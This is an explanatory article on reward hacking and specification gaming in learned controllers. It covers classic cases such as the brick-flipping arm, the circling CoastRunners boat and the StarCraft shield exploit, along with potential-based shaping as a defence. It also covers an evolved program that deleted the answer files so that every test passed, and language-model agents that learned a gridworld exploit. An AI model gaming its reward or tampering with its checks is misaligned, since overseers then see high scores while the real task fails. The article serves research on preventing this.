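# Reward hacking in learned controllers: classic cases and proposed defences

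## What reward hacking is and how controllers are trained

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises a computer program's training score while failing or harming the task the score was meant to represent. It can occur wherever engineers set a search process to maximise a number, including in the learned controllers that steer robots, vehicles, game characters and industrial processes. A learned controller, which researchers also call a "policy", is a rule that picks an action in each situation. A training program finds this rule by trial and error, keeping the changes that bring in more reward. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game circled a lagoon hitting targets for points and never finished the race. Some researchers prefer the term "specification gaming", which means nearly the same thing.

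### The training loop

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. At each 50-millisecond step, the controller receives the state, which here is a list of numbers giving the angles and speeds of the joints, the position and orientation of both bricks, and their distances from the gripper. It outputs an action, nine velocities for the six arm joints and three fingers. The simulator then computes the next state, and a formula the designers wrote, called the reward function, turns the situation into a single number, the reward. After 150 steps the episode ends and the arm starts again from a random position.

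The training program records each state, action, reward and next state. It uses these records to fit a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow a given action in a given state, and adjusts the controller slightly to favour actions with higher estimates. It then collects more records with the altered controller and repeats the process for millions of steps. The designers' intentions affect this process only through the reward function and the simulated world they built.

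Training pushes up the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an episode has two steps. Behaviour A earns 1 on the first step and behaviour B earns 2 on the second, with no other rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, A has a return of 1 and B has a return of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so training favours B. With $\gamma = 0.4$, B's return drops to 0.8 and training favours A. A small reward that comes soon and often can therefore outweigh a large one at the end of a long task. Because chance usually affects the return, researchers compare policies by their expected return, the average over many episodes, written $J(\pi)$ for a policy $\pi$.

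### Why designers train on a proxy

The obvious reward for the brick task is 1 once the first brick sits on the second, and 0 until then. Popov and colleagues tried this, and the arm never learned the full task when it started from the ordinary positions. An untrained controller moves more or less at random, so it almost never grasps a brick and then stacks it, and the training program has almost no rewards to learn from.

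NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its goal, "Ascension", requires the player to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Software can easily detect Ascension, but it happens so rarely that rewarding it alone provides no usable signal (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, *AI Finds A Way*, 2026). Researchers commonly train on the game score instead, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters.

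Other objectives are impractical or impossible to measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its running example. The true objective might be how happy a user would be with the office after inspecting it for a few hours. No user can do that for every training episode, so the designers reward something easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The robot also sees the office only through its camera, so if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can score as well by covering the camera as by cleaning.

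A proxy reward is a reward that stands in for the true objective. It may track the objective well until somebody optimises it. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for using bleach. Normally, a robot that uses more bleach has probably cleaned more, but this one can earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Bleach use correlates with cleaning among the behaviours people have seen, but training searches well outside those behaviours, where the correlation may not hold.

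### The brick that turned over

To help the arm learn, Popov and colleagues added shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for intermediate progress. At each step, the arm received 0.125 for reaching (fingers close to the first brick), 0.25 for grasping (that brick at least 3 cm above the table), and 1.0 for stacking the bricks. The fullest version also included rewards that rose smoothly as the fingers neared the first brick and as the arm carried it towards the second. With only the grasping and stacking rewards, the arm slowly learned to grasp. With the reaching reward added, it learned to grasp faster, but it learned nothing beyond grasping. The arm learned to stack from the ordinary starting positions only with the fullest version.

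Several versions of the reward went wrong. The 3 cm rule depends on the assumption, stated in the paper, that the brick can be that high only if the arm is holding it. But the height depends on which point of the brick is measured. In one version the designers used the wrong point, and the arm learned to collect the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) retells the case with a red brick and a blue one, and identifies the point as the red brick's bottom face, which is in the air when the brick lies upside down.

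Flipping the brick earned the same 0.25 as a real grasp and needed far less precision. On the published values (the faulty version may have had others), an arm that flips the brick at step 20 collects 0.25 on each of the 130 remaining steps, or 32.5 before discounting. An arm that hovers near the brick and fails to grasp it gets at most half of that. Stacking would have earned more than flipping, since an arm that stacked the bricks at step 60 would collect 1.0 on each of the last 90 steps. But training improves a controller gradually, and the flip was much easier to reach. In a similar failure, the arm kept holding the brick instead of stacking it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

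Krakovna and colleagues describe the reward as based on the height of the brick's bottom face, which suggests that it increased with height. The table in the original paper instead lists a fixed reward for any height above a threshold. If the reward had increased with height, lifting the brick would have earned more than flipping it.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. These conditions are easy to write down, but also easy to miss until somebody has seen the flip. Popov and colleagues also found a way to do without shaping. They started episodes at random points along successful runs, so the arm was often close to finishing, and it then learned the task from the plain reward for stacking within a million steps. However, someone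 must supply the successful runs, and theirs came from a controller they had already trained.

### Definitions, informal and formal

Amodei and colleagues say reward hacking occurs when the objective function has a clever, easy solution that formally maximises it but perverts the spirit of what the designer intended. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the letter of the specification without achieving the intended outcome, and they count the training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward. Both definitions depend on an intention that nobody has fully written down, so people can disagree about particular cases. Krakovna and colleagues accept this. They place the flipped brick on a spectrum with Move 37, a pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts, and they say that no objective test separates the two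 kinds of surprise.

A mathematical definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. Take a proxy with expected return $J_1$, a true reward with expected return $J_2$, and a set of policies. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

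In words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward, so this pair of rewards is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

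Reward hacking becomes possible again if the robot may act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward slightly but nearly halves the true reward.

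Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Over all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose their actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically, in which case the proxy is as good as the true reward. The reason is geometric. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that state, with discounting, times the reward for doing so. Each policy is thus a point in a space of discounted visit counts, and each reward function is a direction in which return increases. The stochastic policies together fill a solid region, so from a point inside it one can move a little way in any direction. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small move increases the return under one and decreases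 it under the other.

A finite set of policies is an exception because it consists of separate points with no small moves between them. The proxy's direction can then tilt away from the true reward's without reversing the order of any two policies. The deterministic policies of a finite environment form such a set, which is why the proxy for attic and bedroom was safe until the robot could randomise. Skalse and colleagues show that any finite set with at least two policies that differ in their visit counts has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor just a copy of the true reward. Restrictions that sound more practical do not help, because the policies within some margin of the best return still fill a solid region, and so do the almost deterministic policies.

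The theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking, but it is weak evidence about how often hacking occurs, because the definition counts losses of any size and policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, yet a policy that did so and left the dishes dirty would be enough to make the pair of reward functions hackable. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and advise restricting the available policies, limiting how hard training optimises, or not maximising a reward at all.

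### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

Dharna and colleagues sort hacks by what the designers got wrong: either the reward function rewards the wrong thing, or it is reasonable but the environment has a flaw that controllers can exploit. Their cases from the strategy game StarCraft II include one of each. In one, the controllers earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which could regrow their shields. The controllers repeatedly let the shields recover and shot them down again. In the other, the controllers left the zone in which they had control of their units, and the game's built-in program took over and fought the battle for them.

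The distinction is useful because it helps designers decide what to fix, but it isn't sharp. The researchers addressed the runaway units by changing how the boundary worked. They could instead have subtracted reward whenever the built-in program took over, and Dharna and colleagues say they would then have classified the same behaviour as a flawed reward. The reward and the environment together specify the task, so a designer can often fix a flaw by changing either one. Krakovna and colleagues count even simulator bugs as mistaken assumptions in the specification.

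A further category is *reward tampering*, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) defines as interference with the process that produces the reward, such as the code that computes it or the memory that holds it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes something close to this in software that evolves repairs for faulty programs. One candidate program deleted the files that held the correct answers. With nothing to compare against, the test gave perfect scores to that program and all the other candidates. Skalse and colleagues note that the boundary of this category is also imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering whose effects show up in the state.

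### The catalogues as evidence

Most of what researchers know about hacking in controllers comes from collected cases. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna merged several earlier lists into a master list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She invited submissions from the public and included only behaviours that are clearly hacks, not merely poor solutions. By April 2020 the list had about 60 entries. Lehman and colleagues used mailing lists to ask for submissions from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures. They received 90 and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection of first-hand accounts. In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues published a sequel with 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented by the scientists involved. Some anecdotes in both papers describe welcome discoveries unrelated to hacking.

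The catalogues show that reward hacking happens under very different training methods. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures for speed over the ground and got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Reinforcement learning later produced closely related hacks. This recurrence suggests that the problem comes more from the objective and the environment than from any one algorithm.

Catalogues of reward hacking cases can't show how often it happens. Their editors chose striking cases, and nobody counted the training runs that went as planned, which makes hacking look more common than it is. Researchers also patch dull exploits without reporting them and may never notice others, which makes it look less common. Lehman and colleagues call the gap between intended and actual selection "likely the most common way" in which digital evolution surprises its practitioners, but they base this on experience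 rather than a count. Estimating a rate requires fixing the proxy rewards before seeing the results. Skalse and colleagues cite one such experiment, in which Pan and colleagues wrote proxy rewards for several environments and found hacking in five of nine settings, though that fraction depends on which proxies they chose to write.

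## The bicycle that rode in circles, and shaping rewards that make loops worthless

Shaping rewards give a controller credit for progress towards a goal, as the reaching and grasping rewards did for the brick-stacking arm. They go wrong when the controller can undo its progress without penalty and repeat it, earning the same reward each time. Two cases from the 1990s, a bicycle and a robot footballer, made this problem well known and led to a way of writing shaping rewards that provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

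### The bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a controller to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They used Sarsa, a learning method that estimates the return from each action in each situation and updates the estimate after every step. In their first experiments, they gave the controller extra reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They explained that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

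A bicycle circling some way from the goal heads towards it for about half of each lap and away from it for the other half. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, it gets 40 metres closer and then 40 metres farther away. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained and there is no penalty for moving away, each lap earns the reward for 40 metres of progress. After 25 laps, the controller has collected the reward for a kilometre of progress, and the bicycle is back where it started.

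Later retellings have changed the story. *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, an online collection, describes the bicycle as riding in "tiny circles", although a lap at the reported radius is between about 125 and 315 metres long. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides, attributes the circling to a reward for balancing, which can make it better for a controller to stay upright and keep circling than to risk a fall by turning towards the goal. That could happen, but Randløv and Alstrøm described a different fault, and they did eventually get their bicycle to the goal.

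### The footballer that vibrated

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) discusses the bicycle together with a robot that was learning to play football. Possession matters in football, so the robot's trainers rewarded it for touching the ball. The robot stayed beside the ball and "vibrated", touching it again and again, and made no attempt to score. Each touch earned a reward, and backing off a few centimetres to touch the ball again brought no penalty.

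There is less evidence for this case than for the bicycle. *Examples of AI's behaving badly* traces it to David Andre and Astro Teller, who trained the robot and described it in a personal communication to Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 1999 paper. Andre and Teller did publish an account of learned football players, *Evolving Team Darwin United*, but it doesn't mention vibrating and may concern a different experiment. It describes an entry for the 1998 RoboCup simulation contest, in which an evolutionary process wrote the players' programs by mutating and recombining code.

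The scoring rules for that team limited what a player could gain from intermediate progress. Andre and Teller ranked their objectives and scaled the scores so that each outweighed everything below it. Getting near the ball could change a player's score by at most a thousandth, kicking it by at most a hundredth, and keeping it in the opponents' half by at most a tenth. Goals counted for whole points and a win for tens of points. A player earned the full kicking score only if it sent the ball out of its own kicking range, so trembling against the ball would have earned little.

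This ranking works because the evolutionary process evaluates a whole game at once, and each score has a maximum. Rewards given at every step can add up without limit unless the designer caps the total. A hundredth of a point per touch adds up to 100 points after 10,000 touches. Parr notes that designers can try to balance the size of each reward by hand, but this is tricky in practice.

### When a loop is worth more than the goal

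Klassen explains the bicycle's behaviour with a small track on which each step gives a reward of −1, a step in the right direction adds 3, and reaching the goal adds 100. If the goal is ten forward steps away, a forward step gives 3 − 1 = 2, a backward step gives −1, and the tenth forward step, which reaches the goal, gives 3 − 1 + 100 = 102.

A controller that shuttles one step forward and one step back for ever has the return

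$$2 - \gamma + 2\gamma^2 - \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

and one that goes straight to the goal has the return

$$2(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^9) + 100\gamma^9.$$

With a discount factor of 0.999, shuttling is worth about 501 and going to the goal about 119, so the best policy is to shuttle. Lowering the discount factor to 0.99, with the same track and rewards, reduces these values to about 51 and 110, so the best policy is to go to the goal. The best policy changes between 0.995 and 0.996.

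The shuttle earns 1 point every two steps, or half a point per step on average. With a discount factor of 0.999, an endless stream of rewards is worth about as much as 1,000 undiscounted steps, and with 0.99, about 100. The goal is close and gives its reward only once, so discounting hardly affects its value. A designer might well raise the discount factor to make a controller more far-sighted, which on this track would create the hack.

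Episode length has a similar effect. Without discounting, going to the goal earns 120 and shuttling for *T* steps earns *T*/2, so shuttling earns more once episodes can last more than 240 steps. A shaping reward that looked safe in short test runs can therefore fail in longer episodes.

### Paying for position

The obvious repair is to charge for moving away as much as the controller earns for moving closer. Ng and colleagues worked out the exact form that this charge should take. The designer assigns a number to every state, called its potential and written Φ(*s*), which is higher for more promising states. When the controller moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives the shaping reward

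$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the base reward, meaning the reward the task had before shaping. The potential works like height on a hillside. The controller earns reward for climbing and pays it back on the way down, so a walk that ends where it started brings no profit.

To see that this leaves the best policies unchanged, follow the controller through any sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ and add up the shaping rewards, discounting each one by its delay. The first contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second arrives one step later, so it contributes

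$$\gamma\,[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] = \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1).$$

The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same thing happens at each later state, and after *T* steps only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If γ is below 1 and the potentials have some upper and lower limit, the first term shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. The total is then −Φ(*s*₀), which depends on where the controller started and on nothing it did afterwards. This holds for every sequence of states, so it also holds for the average over sequences when chance plays a part. For any policy π that starts in state *s*, the expected return with shaping, $V'_\pi(s)$, is therefore related to the expected return without it by

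$$V'_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s) - \Phi(s).$$

Shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's return, so the differences between policies' returns stay the same and the best policies remain the best.

Klassen's slides derive the same result from the Bellman equation, in which an action's value equals its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting Φ(*s*) from both sides turns the equation for the original task into the equation for the shaped one. Klassen also notes that the identity holds for every policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

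A reward with potential-based shaping therefore ranks all policies in the same order as its base reward, so the two are an unhackable pair as Skalse and colleagues define the term.

On the ten-step track, the potential can start at 0 and rise by 3 with each forward step, reaching 27 just before the goal. The goal has potential 0 because the episode ends there. The first step forward then earns a shaping reward of 3γ, where γ is the discount factor. Stepping back earns −3, which is discounted to −3γ because it comes one step later, so the two rewards cancel for any value of γ.

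The shuttle now receives only step penalties, so its return falls to −1,000 at γ = 0.999 and −100 at γ = 0.99. Going to the goal returns about 89 and 82 respectively, the same as without shaping. The controller is still rewarded immediately for progress, since at γ = 0.999 each of the first nine forward steps earns almost 3. The final step subtracts the 27 points of potential the controller has built up, but the goal reward of 100 more than offsets this.

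Parr says designers sometimes leave out the discount factor and use Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). This is the simple version of the repair, which gives 3 for a step forward and −3 for a step back. When later rewards count for less, these rewards no longer cancel exactly. The controller in effect receives an extra (1 − γ)Φ(*s′*) for each state it enters, a small reward for staying where the potential is high. On the track with γ = 0.999, this is at most 0.027 per step, far too little to offset the step penalty of 1. It could matter in a task with no step penalty and a large potential.

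### Choosing the potential

The proof holds for any potential, including a useless one. The ideal potential is each state's value in the original task, which is the expected return of the best policy from that state. Every state in the shaped task then has a best value of zero, so a controller can find the best action by comparing expected immediate rewards. A designer who knew the original values would not need to train a controller, but a rough estimate can still help.

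Ng and colleagues tested rough estimates on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step earned a reward of -1, and a move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They reasoned that an attempt to move towards the goal gains about 0.8 squares on average, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential.

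In a second grid the learner had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Here they used a potential that depended on *n*, the number of flags collected so far, and *t*, an estimate of the steps needed:

$$\Phi = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t.$$

Each flag raises this potential by a fifth of *t*. The state records which flags the learner already has, so the learner cannot earn the same increase twice. In both grids, learning was faster with these potentials than without them. Parr says that after this paper everybody changed how they did shaping.

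Taylor, Harutyunyan and Bowling regard the method's need for a well-defined potential function as a limitation, since a designer may have useful knowledge that is hard to express as one number per state. For example, "brake before you turn" is advice about the order of actions, and is little help in judging how promising any single state is.

### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplying the whole reward by a positive number may make a worse policy optimal "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. In a particular task, though, a shaping reward that isn't potential-based may cause no hacking. On the ten-step track, the plain bonus of 3 for each forward step isn't potential-based, yet with a discount factor of 0.99 the best policy still goes to the goal.

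By the theorem, any other kind of shaping reward changes the best policy in some task. The reason is easiest to see without discounting. Suppose the shaping rewards around some loop add up to more than zero. In a task where the penalties for the steps of that loop are small enough, going round it for ever earns more than any finite prize. If the shaping rewards add up to less than zero, they can deter the controller from going round the loop in a task where it should, such as patrolling a building.

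The remaining possibility is that every loop adds up to exactly zero. If the controller can always get back to where it came from, any two routes from the start to a state *s* must then collect the same total shaping reward, because the same return path would complete a loop with either one. If we call that total the potential Φ(*s*), the shaping reward for a single step is the potential of the new state minus that of the old one, which is the form that Ng and colleagues proposed.

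A designer who knows the task well can use this slack. On the track, a penalty of only 1 for each backward step would make the undiscounted shuttle worthless, since a round trip would earn 3 and lose 3, counting the penalty of 1 that applies to every step. But if somebody later reduced that per-step penalty, the loop would yield a net reward again. The full backward penalty of 3 works whatever the per-step penalty is, so a designer who is unsure of the task, or expects it to change, has good reason to use the potential-based form.

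### Endings, and flaws in the base reward

The proof relied on the remaining term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, shrinking to zero. In an episode that ends after a few steps, it does not, so the controller's return still includes the discounted potential of the final state.

Suppose the bicycle loses one point per step and can either park at once, which takes 1 step, or ride into a wall, which takes 10. Both end the episode without a prize, so parking is better, with a score of −1 against −10. If the potential is 0 at the start and 30 at the wall, then without discounting the ride scores −10 + 30 = 20, and the controller learns to ride into the wall. Giving every ending a potential of zero restores the original scores. Klassen states this condition explicitly for the undiscounted case, and a 2017 paper by Grześ is about potential-based shaping in episodic learning. The mistake is easy to make because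 a designer who uses distance to the goal as a potential will naturally give different values to different endings, including crashes and time limits.

The guarantee is also limited to the relation between the shaped reward and the base reward. For example, the designers of the brick-stacking arm gave it a reward of 0.25 at every step while the brick appeared to be off the table, so an arm that flipped the brick over could collect 32.5 in an episode. If they had instead used the same faulty height measurement to set a potential, the arm would have gained 0.25 once for the flip and lost it again by the end of the episode. Stacking would have remained the best policy even though the measurement was wrong.

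But potential-based shaping also preserves hacks that come from a fault in the base reward, such as points that a racing boat can collect forever, or from a simulator bug that the base reward lets a controller exploit. It may help the controller find such hacks sooner.

### What shaping does to learning

The theorem concerns the best policies, but doesn't establish how quickly training finds them or whether it finds them in the time available. Many learning methods keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) clarifies the effect of shaping on training by comparing two learners that use such a table. One receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its table starts with Φ(*s*) added to every entry for state *s*.

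Suppose both learners take action *a* in state *s*, receive the base reward *r* and arrive in *s′*. Q-learning, a standard method, corrects the old estimate by a fraction of its error. For the learner with shaping rewards, the error is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a).$$

For the other learner, the potentials are already inside the table, so the error is

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\,[Q(s', a') + \Phi(s')] - [Q(s, a) + \Phi(s)].$$

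The two expressions are equal, because Φ(*s′*) is the same for every action *a′* and can move outside the maximum. Both learners therefore make the same correction after the same experience, and by induction their tables always differ by Φ(*s*). Most methods for choosing actions depend only on the differences between values within a state, so the two learners also behave identically. Wiewiora says the result extends to Sarsa, the method used for the bicycle.

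For a learner that stores its values in a table, potential-based shaping amounts to choosing the initial guesses. It therefore cannot change the final answer, given enough experience, but it can slow learning. In tasks where the learner must find a goal, initial values that are too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In a deterministic task, initial values that are too high avoid this by keeping the learner exploring. A potential that makes the right route look bad at first can waste a great deal of training.

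Wiewiora advised setting the initial values directly instead of using shaping rewards. This is simple when the values are stored in a table but harder when states are continuous, and Wiewiora thought shaping might still be useful there. Most modern robot controllers are in this second group, since a neural network has no separate entry for each state that a designer could fill in.

### Tests on a humanoid and in a grid

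*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared potential-based and ordinary shaping rewards on a humanoid robot learning to move about. The potential-based terms sped up learning only slightly. Their main advantage was that they were easier to tune, because the results depended much less on their scale. This fits the theory, in which rescaling an ordinary bonus can change the best policy but rescaling a potential changes only the guidance.

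A more recent test of shaping gave mixed results. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) trained two controllers together, one to do a task and a backup to avoid breaking a safety rule. In this arrangement, called shielding, the backup takes over when the first controller proposes an action that looks too risky. The state of a small automaton records where the current episode stands relative to a violation of the rule. The backup learns from a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Because this signal is sparse, Goodall and Belardinelli tried adding a shaping term to the cost.

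They compared two versions on a grid of 225 squares, with an automaton of 22 states. Both versions add γ*v*(*q′*) − *v*(*q*) to the cost when the automaton moves from state *q* to state *q′*, so both are potential-based and differ only in *v*. The "automated" version calculates *v* by solving a simplified problem on the automaton, which gives higher values to states closer to a violation. The "cycle-based" version sets *v* to the length of the shortest path back to the automaton's initial state, so the backup gains by returning there quickly.

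Learning became slightly unstable and settled on a worse policy with the automated version, but was steadier and reached the best policy with the cycle-based one. The difference was greater in a simpler method that has no backup controller and subtracts the cost, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the task reward. The automated version made that controller so cautious that it earned no reward, while the cycle-based version improved both safety and task performance. Goodall and Belardinelli take this as a sign that such weights are hard to tune, since small shifts in the cost can upset the balance between safety and the task.

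These results do not contradict the theorem of Ng and colleagues, which is about optimal policies, not what a learner reaches in a limited number of steps. Wiewiora's equivalence suggests a possible explanation for the collapse. Adding a potential to a heavily weighted cost is like starting the learner with very low estimates for every state near a violation, and it may then never explore far enough to correct them. Goodall and Belardinelli did not test this explanation.

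The cycle-based version also departs slightly from the theory. The proof requires finite potentials, but this version assigns an infinite *v* to violation states because no path leads back from them. The comparison covers one grid and learners that use tables. The paper also tests a neural-network version of RECREG on an Atari game and simulated vehicles, but does not include it in the shaping comparison.

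## The racing boat that never finished, and rewriting the reward

Potential-based shaping does not fix a fault in the base reward. Designers who find such a fault usually rewrite the reward, train a new controller and look at what it does. The best-known faulty base reward is the built-in score of a boat-racing game.

### CoastRunners

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the case in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post on OpenAI's blog. OpenAI was running reinforcement learning experiments on games, including CoastRunners, through Universe, its software for training and measuring AI agents. Most people would say the aim of CoastRunners is to finish a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would still reflect how well a player raced,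 and put the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

The trained controller scored highly without finishing the race. It found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing the circle to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. The controller still scored about 20 percent higher on average than human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course in the normal way.

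Better training might have stopped the robot arm from flipping its brick, but it would not have stopped the boat from circling in the lagoon, because circling earned more reward than finishing the race.

Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game and link it to a standard collection of Atari games, but OpenAI ran it through Universe.

The scoring rule rewards hitting targets along the route. Following the route is the obvious way to hit them, but the same rule can favour racing or circling, depending on the track. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each target is worth 1 point and that a full course has 40 targets and takes 100 seconds. Racing then earns 0.4 points per second, while a 6-second circle in the lagoon that hits three targets earns 0.5. If the targets took 10 seconds to reappear, circling would earn at most 0.3 points per second, less than racing. If they never reappeared,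 circling would earn only 3 points in total.

Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had lacked a lagoon. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the arithmetic supports them. A designer cannot tell whether a reward function is safe by checking the function alone.

OpenAI's post suggested three alternatives to writing a new scoring formula. The controller could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish, or it could receive human feedback. It could also train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward from them, which might favour finishing because racing games usually do. Clark and Amodei warned that if driving off the road brings little penalty in most racing games, a controller trained this way might apply that lesson where leaving the road is dangerous.

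### The same race on a small grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a version of the boat race small enough to work out by hand. The track is a ring of eight cells, and every second cell has an arrow pointing clockwise. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and entering an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow adds 3. An episode lasts 100 steps. The environment also records a performance score, hidden from the controller, equal to the boat's clockwise movement minus its anticlockwise movement.

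A boat that drives round the track earns 3 − 1 = 2 on entering an arrow cell and −1 on entering the plain cell after it. A boat that repeatedly enters one arrow cell and backs out also earns 2 and then −1 each time.

| Behaviour | Rewards, in order | Reward per step | Return after 100 steps | Laps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving round the track | 2, −1, 2, −1, … | 0.5 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Back and forth on one arrow cell | 2, −1, 2, −1, … | 0.5 | 50 | 0 |

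Going back and forth earns the same rewards in the same order as driving laps, so the two behaviours have equal value under any discount factor. Leike and colleagues trained controllers with two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to go back and forth, probably because this is easier to learn: it requires the right action in two cells, rather than the eight needed for a lap.

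Driving laps and going back and forth earn the same proxy reward, so switching from laps to the exploit is not quite reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it. But a boat that drives laps and wastes an occasional move scores slightly less than one that goes back and forth perfectly. Switching from the first to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true objective, which fits the definition.

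Leike and colleagues note that the reward is not potential-based. But a potential that depended only on the boat's position would not help much, because a lap and a back-and-forth move both end where they began, so neither would earn anything. The designer needs to reward only the lap. A penalty of 3 for backing off an arrow cell would achieve this, since going back and forth would then earn 2 and lose 4, while a lap would still earn 4.

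Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran the same race with language models choosing the moves. The models saw the grid as text, with no description of the goal or the reward, and had 50 steps. In one episode GPT-5-mini settled into moving back and forth between two cells, even though its written reasoning described the oscillation. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps and averaged 24.07 points, close to the half point per step in the table.

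Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. All of them learned the back-and-forth exploit. The two largest earned about 22 per episode and finished with a performance score near zero. Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure of exploration, since the models never tried a full lap. That cannot be the whole explanation, because laps earn no more than the exploit, so the reward would not have favoured laps even if a model had tried one.

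### Shields that regrow and flowers that move

The StarCraft units that let enemy shields recover were exploiting a similar renewable source of reward. They came from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark Samvelyan and colleagues built in 2019. Two small armies fight, and a separate controller commands each unit on the learning side. The reward counted both lost hit points and lost shield points, but units of one race, the Protoss, regrow their shields and not their hit points.

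If an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points (illustrative figures), a controller that kills it at once earns credit for 150 points of damage and nothing more. A controller that strips the shield, waits for it to regrow and strips it again earns credit for 50 points each time, limited only by the length of the battle. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the controllers spared enemies they could have killed. The designers later patched the exploit. One possible rewrite of the reward subtracts the shield points an enemy regrows, which caps the credit for that enemy at 150. Another rewards only victory, but that brings back the problem of sparse rewards.

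Dharna and colleagues also report a case from Pokémon Red, a long adventure game in which a player may take tens of thousands of actions before reaching a major goal. Peter Whidden wanted his controller to explore, so he rewarded it for seeing new things. His program stored shrunken screenshots and compared the current screen with them at each step. If none matched closely enough, the program rewarded the controller and added the current screen to the collection.

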